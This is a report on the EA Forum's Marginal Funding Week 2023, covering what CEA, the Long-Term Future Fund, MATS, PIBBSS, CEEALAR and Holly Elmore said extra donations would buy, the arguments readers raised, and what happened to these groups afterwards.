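# EA Forum Marginal Funding Week 2023: what AI safety groups said extra donations would buy

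## How the week worked and who took part

Marginal Funding Week was an online fundraising event held from 14 to 21 November 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that runs the Forum and a series of conferences, asked charities and projects of all kinds what they would do with extra donations. Several groups working on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, sent in answers, as did funders of such work. CEA was also short of money and raising funds for itself.

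Marginal Funding Week was part of a longer programme called Giving Season, which Lizka, a member of CEA's online team, announced on 23 October in *Plans for Giving Season 2023* (2023). The programme aimed to improve conversations about donating, raise money for good projects that winter, and raise more for them in later years. From 7 to 14 November, Forum users wrote about their own giving and fundraising. Marginal Funding Week came next. From 21 to 28 November, CEA ran Donation Debate Week, in which people argued over where donations should go. The October plan had described this as a week for estimating cost-effectiveness. From 1 to 15 December, users voted on how to divide a shared pot of donations among three winners. Only people who had an account by 22 October could vote, a rule meant to stop anyone from signing up friends to swing the result.

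Taking part in the November week took little effort. An organisation could write a full post or leave a short answer in a common thread, *How would your project use extra funding?*, which Lizka opened on the first day. Lizka suggested that each answer name the project, describe what extra donations would pay for, and perhaps include a donation link and some evidence of past results. Outsiders could guess at a project's plans if they made clear that they were guessing. Lizka linked to an example from August, in which the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, described the kinds of grant it could afford at different levels of income. Readers could ask follow-up questions, with no promise of a reply. Taking part was voluntary in 2023, but the Forum made it a condition of entry for the votes of the next two years, according to the EA Forum's *Marginal Funding Week (2024)* and *Marginal Funding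 Week 2025*.

### Why money was short in 2023

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. The day before, the staff of its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, resigned in an open letter, warning that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had committed to, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). The Future Fund was less than a year old, but Stephen McAleese, in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The loss of expected future funding was larger. Skoglund and Jona (2023), in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, put it at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year across "longtermist" causes, which aim to protect the far future.

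That left these groups relying on Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023 and was probably the field's largest funder. In November 2022 it paused most new longtermist commitments while its staff worked out how far to raise their funding bar, the standard an application must reach to get money. Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months and set a new bar based on that ranking. About 40% of the foundation's longtermist money over that period would have cleared the new bar outright, and another 30% would have passed only under certain conditions. Holden Karnofsky attributed the higher bar to the loss of other funders, a fall in the value of Meta shares, and growth in the number of people doing this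 kind of work. He still expected total longtermist spending to hold steady or rise, so much of the shortage came from more applicants competing for the same money.

Smaller grantmakers were also affected, because many of them relied partly on Open Philanthropy's money. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) reported that the foundation had supplied 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 and 84% of that of its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund. In 2023 it replaced those fixed grants with temporary donation matching, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. Both funds now had to raise money from other donors before they could receive the match.

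Skoglund and Jona noted, however, that Open Philanthropy's AI teams were short of staff rather than money, with a single grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. They also reported that two new funders had drawn roughly 500 and 600 applications for fairly small pots of money, but cautioned that nobody outside those funders knew how many of the applications deserved a grant. The funding shortage looks real for small projects, but some of it was a shortage of people to read applications, which a donor who already knew a small group well could get around.

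### Marginal donations and funding gaps

A marginal donation is money given on top of what an organisation already expects. Its value depends on the extra work it pays for, which may be very different from the organisation's average work. For example, about half of CEA's $31.4 million budget for 2023 was for events, mainly conferences, but an extra dollar might help to hire an organiser in Boston.

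A funding gap is the difference between an organisation's planned budget and its expected income. For its 2024 event, the EA Forum defined it more loosely as the difference between an organisation's resources and what it needs to achieve its goals. The budget definition is easier to check because goals can grow almost without limit.

CEA's own appeal, which its interim head Ben West posted on 20 November, shows how the sum works. West expected the 2024 budget to fall somewhere between $28.2 million and $32.2 million and took the low end. He assumed that Open Philanthropy would cover 80%, as it had in 2023, and that other established donors would give about $2 million:

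$28.2m − (80% × $28.2m) − $2m ≈ $3.6m

Most of the uncertainty was about Open Philanthropy's share, which it had not yet agreed to. If it paid 70% instead of 80%, the gap would grow to about $6.5 million. If it paid 80% but CEA's budget was at the top of West's range, the gap would be about $4.4 million. CEA was spending about 20% less than its 2023 budget, and setting the 2024 budget at that pace would shrink the gap to roughly $3 million on the same assumptions. CEA had enough money, in hand or firmly promised, to operate until June 2024.

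A grantmaker's funding gap is even less exact, because its "planned budget" depends on a judgement about how many applications deserve money. In August, Linch and calebp estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund should ideally pay out $1 million a month. With $200,000 in running costs, its budget for six months came to $6.2 million. They expected $700,000 from individual donors, which matching would raise to $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. Individuals would need to give only about $2 million of that, since $2.1 million in matching funds would remain. Two weeks later, the fund had raised $3.3 million, including matching, and Linch no longer considered it very short of money for those six months, though it could still make good use of more.

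West gave two examples of what CEA would have done with more money. The first, the Boston organiser, would cost about $110,000 a year. When a reader called that high, the programme's manager explained that $20,000 was for events and other running costs, and the other $90,000 had to cover taxes and benefits as well as pay. It was also an upper limit, based on living costs in San Francisco. The second example was travel grants for people who could not afford to attend CEA's conferences, averaging $1,100 for its main EA Global events and $350 for the smaller EAGx ones. CEA thought it could spend another $295,000 a year on these grants before they started going to people who would have come anyway or would gain less from coming.

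West listed the Forum as a third use for donations but gave no price. He argued that the Forum hosts criticism of powerful people and organisations, and that it feels uncomfortable to ask a large funder to be the main backer of a site where people criticise that funder.

### The argument under CEA's post

The two priced examples total $405,000, about a ninth of the gap. Nuño Sempere, who had already criticised CEA's spending on the Forum, challenged the part without a price. CEA's online team cost about $2 million a year, and Sempere thought the Forum could host criticism just as well on $500,000. He suspected that the appeal was "hiding the ask".

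The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replied that the Forum "doesn't have $2M room for more funding". Existing donors would keep paying for most of it, so only a small part of any new donation would go to the Forum. The reply gave no figure. A shorter version of the appeal on CEA's website, *CEA is fundraising, and funding constrained* (2023), lists only the organiser and the travel grants.

Sempere then made a broader objection that applies to any organisation that raises money this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CEA has $15 million of valuable projects and $20 million of weaker ones left over from years when funding was plentiful. Open Philanthropy sees this and cuts its support from $35 million to $30 million, hoping CEA will drop some of the weaker work. CEA instead announces that $5 million of its best work is at risk and asks the public to save it. Sempere called this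 a "Washington monument strategy", after the tactic of responding to a budget cut by threatening to close a popular attraction. He did not accuse anyone at CEA of doing this deliberately. He wrote that letting people go is hard, and that an organisation that fails to do it ends up in the same position. He advised donors to call the bluff by giving nothing, letting CEA shrink, and seeing which projects survive.

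He also said he would change his mind if CEA's staff numbers and budget were no higher than before FTX. CEA replied that it had spent $4.8 million to $5.8 million less in 2023 than in 2022. Core staff had stayed at 37, but pay made up only about a fifth of spending, and most of the savings had come from event costs. CEA did not plan to replace several people who had left the online team, and it had put off hiring where it could until a permanent chief executive arrived. Sempere asked about 2021, the last year before the Future Fund existed. CEA spent $6.9 million that year and finished it with 24 staff on a comparable count.

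By Sempere's test, CEA had not gone back to its earlier size. At the pace West described, 2023 spending would come to around $25 million, more than three times the 2021 figure. The comparison is a little unfair, since 2021 was a pandemic year in which CEA held one in-person EA Global and no EAGx events, compared with three and nine in 2023. CEA's reply shows that it was cutting spending, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because CEA published no ranking of its projects. A donor could believe that the Boston job would stay empty without new money and still not know whether CEA was spending another $110,000 on something less useful.

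Another commenter on the appeal pointed out that $3.6 million would cover the entire yearly budgets of two smaller organisations, Charity Entrepreneurship and Probably Good, plus half the budget of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Someone else answered that this compared CEA's marginal work with everything the other groups did. They said the fair comparison was between what an extra dollar would do at CEA and what it would do at the other groups, which would probably raise most of their core budgets anyway.

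West had also suggested that outside donations would make CEA less dependent on one funder. A commenter named Jason calculated that Open Philanthropy would supply 80% of the budget if donors filled the whole gap and about 92% if they gave nothing, and saw almost no difference in independence between the two. CEA more or less agreed, and said people should give because they wanted the extra work to happen.

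An anonymous commenter thought it absurd for West to write, without mentioning the FTX fraud, that recent years seemed to have proven the value of the effective altruism community. West conceded that the whole appeal assumed community building does good. Another reader asked whether new donations might go towards a $22.5 million settlement that CEA's parent organisation had just signed with the FTX estate. CEA said they would not, because the money for the settlement was already in place.

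### The AI safety participants

The table lists the groups that the rest of the report covers. The dates of full posts come from *Giving Season (2023)*, the EA Forum's dated index of the season's posts. MATS, PIBBSS and CEEALAR had given their answers by 28 November, when *Meet the candidates in the Forum's Donation Election (2023)* (Lizka, 2023) summarised them.

| Participant | Kind of work | Date (2023) | Form |
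|---|---|---|---|
| Holly Elmore | Political advocacy for AI safety in the US | 14 November | Full post |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Grants to individuals and small projects, many in AI safety | 15 November | Full post, after a shorter answer in the thread |
| MATS | Mentoring and training for new AI safety researchers | 14–28 November | Answer in the thread |
| PIBBSS | AI safety research that draws on the study of natural systems | 14–28 November | Answer in the thread |
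| CEEALAR | Subsidised housing and workspace for people retraining or doing research | 9 November; 14–28 November | Full post before the week, then an answer in the thread |
| Rethink Priorities | Research on several causes, AI governance among them | 15 and 21 November | Two full posts, the second also entered in the thread |

AI safety groups were a minority. Eight of the thread's thirteen answers came from projects with no connection to AI. Four of those eight were from animal welfare groups, including one that sues factory farms. Others came from a family planning charity in Ghana and a project selling subsidised solar pumps to farmers in Malawi. The full posts were similarly mixed, with appeals for fish welfare, tuberculosis screening and research on feeding people after a global disaster.

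The EA Forum later gathered 21 posts in a collection titled *Marginal Funding Week (Giving Season 2023)*, but eight of them were published outside the week. The Long-Term Future Fund's model post is dated 10 August in the EA Forum's *Donation Election (2023)* index, and a matching post from the EA Infrastructure Fund is from 12 October. CEEALAR's full appeal appeared on 9 November, five days before the week began, and the appeals from Giving What We Can and the Against Malaria Foundation appeared just after it ended. The collection also omits the Long-Term Future Fund's post of 15 November, which was part of the week.

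## The Long-Term Future Fund: the grants it narrowly rejected

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave small grants to people and young projects trying to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, mainly from advanced AI and biotechnology. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of four charitable funds that pooled donations and let specialists, most of them working part-time, choose the grants. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the LTFF received 878 applications and funded 263 of them with about $9.1 million. The average grant was $34,600. Linch Zhang, one of the managers, later argued that most major funders would not make grants that small.

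One manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5 after weighing its benefits, drawbacks and cost. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average score was above its bar. The bar had been between 2.0 and 2.5, but a shortage of money had raised it to 2.9 by August 2023. In principle, zero meant a grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant it would do harm even if it cost nothing.

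The managers did not all use the scale in the same way. One explained in a comment that they usually gave a low positive score to a grant that looked slightly harmful, but not worryingly so, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such grants a negative score and offered to change it if others felt strongly. This difference can decide a close case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead manager gives an application 4.5 and a colleague thinks it slightly harmful. If the colleague gives it 1.5, the average is 3.0 and the grant passes the August bar, but if the colleague gives it −1, the average is 1.75 and it fails.

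The fund also tended to approve a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, on the theory that strong individual enthusiasm finds rare big successes better than mild agreement does. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case, a $99,330 grant to a nonprofit that maintains websites for people entering AI safety. The lead manager strongly supported it, two others who had studied it closely doubted that it met the bar, and it passed in a vote. A donor funding the narrowly rejected grants could therefore be paying for projects that every manager found decent or for projects that divided them.

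### What each amount would buy

On 10 August 2023, Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who post on the Forum as Linch and calebp, published a guide to what the fund would pay for at five levels of income over the next six months. Parikh ranked every application from the previous six months by its average score. He then added up the costs from the top of the list and grouped the applications by the total budget needed to reach them. The two managers picked grants at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them to hide the applicants' identities.

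The table gives some of the AI examples. Each row lists projects the fund would probably reject if it raised only the amount in the row above.

| Raised over six months | Funding bar | Examples of AI projects added |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Well above 2.9 | A year's research by a computer science PhD graduate on new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year's work on a new way of interpreting models ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
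| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months of work on safety tests with a senior researcher ($75,000); two weeks on a paper about antitrust law and AI safety ($2,500) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD graduate to change research area after an earlier grant produced little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Travel to present an alignment paper that the managers did not think especially important ($2,000) |

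The fund wanted to raise about $5 million and had roughly $1 million in reserves and firm promises. The top row was mostly a thought experiment, since many of the managers would probably have quit if they had only $100,000 to give away. The $7.5 million row matched the bar from before November 2022, but the fund had never spent that much in six months under the old bar. It could spend that much in 2023 only because it was getting more and better applications.

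Zhang also described a common kind of borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months' pay for a research project. A mentor is excited about the project, but the fund's managers aren't. A typical application of this kind would have just cleared the bar before November 2022 but fallen a little short of the later bar of 2.5.

The post acknowledges several weaknesses in its estimates. Managers scored applications carefully only when they were close to the bar, because they mainly needed to decide which would pass. The descriptions included little about how well each applicant suited the project, which mattered a lot in real decisions. The estimates also assumed that applications would get no better if the fund raised more than it expected. The scoring problem seems to me the most serious of these, but only at the extremes, because rough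 scores can't reliably separate projects at the $7.5 million funding level from those at the $10 million level. The ranking should be fairly good near the bar, where most donations would go.

Another problem, which a reader pointed out, is that choosing grants at random makes a $2,000 trip as likely to appear as a $169,000 research project, although far more of a donor's money goes to the second. The reader suggested making a grant's chance of selection proportional to its size, and the fund accepted the point in its reply.

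### Ten near misses

By 13 September, the fund had enough money for everything in the $1 million row and about half of the $5 million row, according to an update that Linch and calebp added to their fundraising appeal. The fund could then say much more precisely what further donations would pay for.

During Marginal Funding Week, Zhang posted a first answer in the Forum's common thread without checking it with colleagues, describing four narrowly rejected grants worth $125,000 in total and a few reasons for rejecting them. A mathematical physics graduate with high marks and a strong reference had asked for $5,000 to study how AI systems could learn human values in a form people can inspect. The managers turned it down partly because they doubted the problem was tractable. They also narrowly voted against a $50,000 grant to apply theories of agency to existing AI models, despite a very strong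 recommendation from an expert they respected.

The full post followed on 15 November and described ten fictionalised grants. Parikh and Zhang based each on one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months. They stressed that these were among the best applications the fund had rejected. The ten grants totalled about $467,000, and all but one involved AI. The exception was $25,000 to study how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere.

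Five of the ten were for AI research, and they made up two-thirds of the total cost:

- **Lie detectors for language models ($50,000).** The applicant wanted nine months to study what language models know and to build tools that detect when they are lying. An earlier grant from the fund had gone fairly well, but the results were not in the top 5% of the previous year's.
- **A PhD on reward learning ($100,000).** This would pay for 16 months of work on AI systems that learn what people want from incomplete observations. Several different goals can fit the same observations, so a system may learn the wrong one. The student had moved away from the original PhD topic and planned two papers on how a model's internal structure develops during training.
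- **Independent alignment research ($130,000).** The applicant would spend a year applying singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn, to AI alignment. The price included computing and living costs in an expensive area.
- **A chess-playing language model ($25,000).** The researcher would try to make the model play less aggressively, as a small test of whether developers can make AI systems follow broad priorities. A previous grant had produced a training dataset and some early analysis.
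- **Learning social norms ($7,000).** A recent master's graduate wanted four months to improve a model that infers social rules, and to submit a paper before starting a PhD.

Three more grants would help people change careers. A software engineer with seven years' experience asked for $50,000, half of his previous salary, to spend six months preparing for a technical AI safety job. Another applicant wanted $40,000 for a six-month policy job search in Washington, including conversations with more than 50 people in the field. The third was a British researcher at a Washington think tank who needed a green card to take up a US government post. The $10,000 grant would mostly pay for an immigration lawyer, and the applicant already had informal job offers.

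The last of the ten grants was $30,000 for a report urging investors in technology companies and chipmakers to press for better AI safety practices. Its author had three years' experience in responsible investment research and would spend four months writing and promoting it.

Most of this money would cover applicants' living costs, and monthly costs varied widely between projects. The norms project would cost $1,750 a month, the lie detector project about $5,600, and the independent alignment research about $10,800, including computing. The descriptions give donors a good idea of who the applicants are and what their projects would cost, but rarely explain why an application fell short, so it is hard to tell whether the fund managers were missing something.

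### What readers asked

One reader asked whether the fund offered applicants less than they requested. Someone willing to work for 80% of the requested salary would deliver the same project with 25% more value per dollar, which might raise a narrowly rejected grant above the funding threshold. The fund replied that it did this fairly regularly, but applicants often had other options that made a 20% cut unattractive. In an earlier discussion, Parikh had also worried that applicants might accept a bad deal because they felt unable to refuse a funder.

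Others thought the list might put people off applying, and suggested publishing grants that had narrowly passed instead. Parikh shared the worry but decided that openness was better on balance. There was some evidence for the worry, since a software developer had commented after the August post that it made funding their own work seem less worthwhile and earning money to donate more attractive. The fund answered that people are poor judges of their own chances and should usually just apply.

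It also said that grants just above the bar looked much like the ones on the list, with no sharp drop in quality around the bar, though there had been one in the past. The next grant that donors pay for should therefore be nearly as good as the last one the fund made. It also means that an applicant's result could depend on which managers happened to score the application.

A donor could still doubt that any of this work was worth funding. In August, a LessWrong user said they would have given the fund $300,000 to $400,000 immediately if they were not worried that AI safety work was helping to make AI more powerful. Several managers responded, and Zhang and colleagues later summarised the discussion by saying they could not offer strong assurances that the fund's work would do more good than harm. Their report describes one grant that raised this concern, $40,000 to help two researchers turn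 work on steering language models into academic papers. Better steering could also make the models more commercially useful. Zhang thought the grant was probably the right decision.

Parikh was also considering investigating what established organisations would do with extra funding, to decide whether the fund should support them instead of small projects. He advised donors to give more if these projects looked better than the alternatives, and less otherwise.

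### What a matched gift adds

The fund needed $1.75 million from other donors to collect the full $3.5 million of Open Philanthropy's two-for-one match, and it had received $1.28 million of that by mid-November. The remaining $470,000 would bring in $940,000 in matching funds, for a total of $1.41 million, about three times the cost of the ten narrowly rejected grants.

The effect of a single $10,000 gift depended on other donors. If they left part of the match unused, the gift would bring in $20,000 from Open Philanthropy and the fund would have $30,000 more, enough for the investor report. If they filled the match without it, Open Philanthropy would pay $3.5 million either way, so the fund would gain only the $10,000.

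Zhang guessed that there was about a 60% chance of filling the match. On that guess, the average gain to the fund was:

(60% × $10,000) + (40% × $30,000) = $18,000

This still overstates the benefit to the world, because the matching money had other uses. When EA Funds announced the match, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the money would otherwise probably go to the foundation's other longtermist grants. Suppose a dollar spent there does *v* times as much good as a dollar at the LTFF. If the match would otherwise go unfilled, a $10,000 gift is worth:

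$10,000 + $20,000 × (1 − *v*)

If Open Philanthropy's alternative grants are as good as the LTFF's, *v* is 1 and the gift is worth $10,000, the same as with no match. If they are half as good, the gift is worth $20,000. It is worth $30,000 only if they would do no good. The match was most attractive to donors who trusted the LTFF's judgement more than Open Philanthropy's.

Open Philanthropy's view of the fund was unclear. Zabel said the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement, and a commenter on the August appeal suggested it might be a farewell grant to a fund that no longer met the foundation's bar. Parikh took the match offer and years of earlier grants as some evidence that Open Philanthropy valued the LTFF above its alternatives.

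Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, said in August that the next $1.3 million, including matching, would go to some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. He was unsure about the value of donations beyond roughly $2 million. By mid-November, the fund had raised about $3.8 million, including the match. New applications had arrived since August, but a November donation probably bought less per dollar than an August one.

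### What happened afterwards

The match was full by 21 December 2023, about six weeks before it was due to end. In hindsight, a $10,000 gift in November most likely gave the fund an extra $10,000. The fund immediately told donors it could no longer offer matching. Zhang added that anyone who liked the EA Infrastructure Fund equally well might do better to give there, because its match looked unlikely to fill.

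Zhang and colleagues report that the LTFF paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants between May 2023 and March 2024. That is about $490,000 a month, roughly half the $1 million its managers had considered ideal. The fund accepted 19% of applications, compared with about 30% in the year to March 2023, though applications may have been counted slightly differently in the two periods.

The funding bar peaked around September 2023 and then fell as donations came in. By the time of the report it was back to about its early 2023 level, and the authors told donors to treat the November list as "hypothetical grants that LTFF will narrowly accept". This is fairly good evidence that the extra money paid for the kind of work the post had described, but it doesn't show that the original applicants got their grants. The fund had also become stricter about mechanistic interpretability, a popular area that tries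 to explain how neural networks work, because other funders were now paying for more of it.

In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published another list of grants near its funding bar. The nine examples totaled $566,000, and seven were about AI. They ranged from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a neural network with readable computer programs to $175,000 for a three-year PhD on predicting how AI systems will behave. This time the fund mixed narrow rejections with narrow acceptances without saying which were which. A reader complained that this made it hard to see where the bar was.

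In 2025, EA Funds merged with CEA, which had planned for Open Philanthropy to help with running costs but not with grants. Because of the merger, the fund stopped processing new grants in June and July, and anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until at least August.

The LTFF closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Parikh explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that he and the other managers had found work they thought more valuable, and that many other funders now made similar grants. He also said some of the grants he liked most, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, had caused legal problems for CEA. About $2.8 million of the remaining money would go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

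The successor also makes small, early grants, but it started out with the worry that the field has too few organisations ready to spend donations, rather than too little money. EA Funds expects a large rise in donations from people who have become rich through AI.

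## MATS, PIBBSS, CEEALAR and Holly Elmore: the price of one more researcher or advocate

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly paid individuals to do their own projects. MATS, PIBBSS and CEEALAR ran programmes that such people could join, and each told donors what it cost to support one person. Holly Elmore, an activist who wanted to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems, gave no such figure, but argued that small donors could pay for political work that most grantmakers could not.

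### MATS

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs people who want to enter AI safety research with established researchers for about ten weeks in Berkeley, California. Scholars get an office, housing, seminars and coaching. By mid-November 2023, MATS had money for about 50 scholars and 23 mentors in the round due to start on 8 January. Up to seven more mentors were interested, from organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MATS said it could take another 10 to 15 scholars at $21,000 each, a total of $210,000 to $315,000.

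*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2024) reports that the round had 63 scholars. That was about 13 more than MATS could afford in November and within the range it had asked for, but the retrospective doesn't say who paid for the extra scholars. The number of mentors doesn't seem to have grown. The retrospective names 23 but elsewhere gives the total as 20. MATS was still short of money and took fewer scholars than its mentors wanted.

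After the previous round, MATS surveyed former scholars and found that on average they would have come for $13.50 an hour, including 35% who would have come for nothing. MATS then cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which let it accept about 18 more scholars than it could have at the old rate. That was more people than the appeal had asked donors to fund. MATS acknowledges that the survey could only reach people who had accepted the old stipend, and it had heard of one person whom the lower rate put off.

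The $21,000 also does not include the time of the mentors, who are senior researchers. Of the mentors surveyed, 95% said that spending time on another scholar would take time away from their own projects. Some scholars were also not new to the field. When surveyed, 24% of scholars said that without MATS they might have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done it with one.

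Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but that was a forecast. 36 scholars stayed for a four-month extension, and MATS reports that 75% of them published a paper, a forum post or code. That result is weak evidence about the scholars who would have been last on the list, because MATS chose who stayed on.

A reader of the MATS review asked whether training people for the companies building the most powerful models was the best thing such a programme could do. The reply was that scholars seemed strongly motivated to reduce risks from AI, even if money and status also attracted some of them.

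MATS no longer depends on small gifts to fill its places. Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy, gave it nearly $40 million in 2025.

### PIBBSS

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings people from fields such as neuroscience, physics and law into AI safety research. In November 2023 it was choosing its first research affiliates, who would get longer support than its three-month summer fellows. It expected to take four to six and wanted to make at least two more offers. Each extra affiliate would cost $35,000 for six months, mainly for salary and travel. If the money came too late, PIBBSS would use it for the next round or to keep existing affiliates longer.

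PIBBSS wrote that its results so far supported its approach. A commenter pointed out that the review PIBBSS had linked to contained no research results, and asked for more detail. Dušan Nešić, who ran operations, eventually linked to a review of the 2023 fellowship that did include research, and admitted that it came too late. Donors deciding that November had to rely largely on PIBBSS's word.

The affiliate programme started in January 2024. One of its first projects, on how lying shows up in the internal workings of language models, appeared at a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. By the time PIBBSS appealed for money again on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, it had six affiliates, the most it had expected before asking for extra funding. The cost of an affiliate had risen to about $50,000 for six months, although PIBBSS said this might be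 an overestimate.

PIBBSS now wanted $3 million for 18 months of operations, staff, a fellowship and other work. As of January 2025, it would spend small donations on extra summer fellows, at about $30,000 each, before adding affiliates. Because money was still tight, it had dropped the usual closing retreat from the 2024 fellowship.

### CEEALAR

CEEALAR, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, provides subsidised housing and workspace in a former hotel in Blackpool, England. It cost £12,500 a month to run with an average of 20 residents, or £625 per resident. In November 2023 it had enough money to operate for about three months.

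The immediate cause was a failed application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn. CEEALAR (2023) explained that the SFF had been its largest donor. Greg Colbourn, CEEALAR's founder, offered to match up to £25,000 in donations. The full £50,000 would keep CEEALAR open until the end of May and give it time to apply again.

When a reader asked what would happen to any leftover matching money, Colbourn said there was a 90% chance he would still cover CEEALAR until May, or 65% if too few other people seemed to think it worth funding. The match was partly a test of support, and an early donation may have paid for time that Colbourn would have funded anyway.

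As evidence of its results, CEEALAR listed what current and former residents had done in October. Two had received a grant to start ML4Good UK, which runs short, intensive AI safety courses. Another had a paper accepted at a conference on responsible language models, and a former resident had won a place on an AI fellowship.

The first of these examples has held up well. ML4Good is probably the organisation that CEEALAR did most to bring about, according to a reply under *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (Ujvari and EP, 2025). The organisers of the UK project met at CEEALAR, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation. By late 2025, ML4Good had an 18-month grant to run 18 courses.

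CEEALAR survived but was still short of money. In November 2025, under a new director, it again had about four months of runway and needed £30,000 to repair a roof at risk of collapse. It had hosted 66 people that year. Ujvari and EP give the 2026 budget as £270,000 in one place but elsewhere describe a £330,000 gap as about 90% of the budget, so it is unclear how much CEEALAR needed. CEEALAR planned to run a structured AI safety fellowship, partly because funders find that easier to assess than cheap housing for people with their own plans. Some readers objected that residents' freedom to follow their own plans was what made CEEALAR worth funding.

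### Why the prices don't rank the projects

| Project | Price in November 2023 | Per person-month | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $21,000 for about ten weeks | About $9,400 | A place on a mentored research programme |
| PIBBSS | $35,000 for six months | About $5,800 | Mainly salary and travel |
| CEEALAR | £625 for one month | About $775 | Bed, board and workspace, but no salary |

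At face value, a month at MATS costs twelve times as much as a month at CEEALAR, but a CEEALAR resident also needs savings or another source of income. If the Long-Term Future Fund paid a resident $4,000 a month (an invented figure), supporting that person would cost donors about $4,775 a month, close to the price of a PIBBSS affiliate. The MATS figure is also hard to interpret, because MATS gave no breakdown of the $21,000 and a partner organisation, AI Safety Support, provided the scholars' stipends of $4,800 a month.

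MATS and PIBBSS also gave the price of adding people to programmes that would run anyway. CEEALAR's £625 was the average cost per guest in a building that might close. One more guest would cost much less if there was a spare room, but if CEEALAR ran out of money, all 20 residents would lose their places.

None of the three measured how much useful research an extra person would produce, or compared it with what that person would have done otherwise. Even specialists find this hard. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave $25,000 to the later PIBBSS appeal because he thought PIBBSS backed speculative basic research that other funders neglected. He thought MATS had the better mix of projects overall, but wrote that he didn't really know how to evaluate the kind of research PIBBSS supported and would rather defer to experts. CEEALAR, which opened in 2018, was still planning in late 2025 to build a system to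 track former residents' careers. So asking PIBBSS who its next two affiliates would be was probably more useful to a donor than comparing monthly costs.

### Elmore's case for small donors

Elmore's post of 14 November was about US tax law. Some thirty kinds of organisation are exempt from federal income tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, and their category determines how political they can be. Gifts to charities, which come under section 501(c)(3), are tax-deductible, but charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates for office. "Social welfare" organisations, under section 501(c)(4), can lobby freely, but gifts to them are not deductible.

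Most grantmakers in effective altruism were 501(c)(3) organisations, so they could fund only a limited amount of lobbying. Elmore wrote that many had gone further and restricted their grants to charitable work. Manifund was willing to fund her advocacy as long as such work was not a "substantial" part of what it funded, but its standard contract didn't allow this, so Manifund had to write a different one.

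Individuals can give to lobbying groups, though they may lose a tax deduction by doing so. Elmore pointed out that many small donors don't get one anyway. US taxpayers can either list their deductions or take a standard one, which in 2023 was $13,850 for a single person and $27,700 for a couple filing jointly. A single person who gives away $5,000 and has no other deductions will take the standard one, so a gift to a lobbying group costs them no more than a gift to a charity. If the same person gives $20,000 to a charity and pays tax at 24%, they save about $1,480, because only the $6,150 above the standard deduction reduces their tax.

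Elmore compared the standard deduction with donations alone. This slightly overstates her case, because people who also deduct mortgage interest or state taxes can exceed the standard deduction with smaller donations.

She also suggested giving money directly to individuals, who generally owe tax on grants but not on gifts. Direct gifts would also avoid a grantmaker's overheads. She warned that the giver would have to pay gift tax, but Linch Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that most readers would never owe any. In 2023 a person could give each recipient $17,000 a year without reporting it, and anything above that counted towards a lifetime allowance of about $13 million. Elmore softened her warning but wanted to hear from a tax lawyer.

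Zhang added that people who earn a lot in order to donate usually do better giving to charities, because of the tax deduction. Zhang also said that EA Funds had spent about $700,000 on running costs, less than 2.5% of the more than $30 million it had given out. Zhang had an interest in defending grantmakers, but overheads that low are a weak reason to avoid them.

Elmore's argument shows that small donors face fewer obstacles than foundations when funding political work, but not that the work is worth funding. When a reader asked where to find such work, she suggested herself and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress on AI safety. She had led two protests and would soon need to pay staff, but her published budget was out of date and she had not worked out a new one.

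### What happened to the advocates

A year later, Elmore was running PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for an international treaty to pause development of the most powerful AI. She had considered setting it up as a 501(c)(4), but PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income and the law limits its lobbying.

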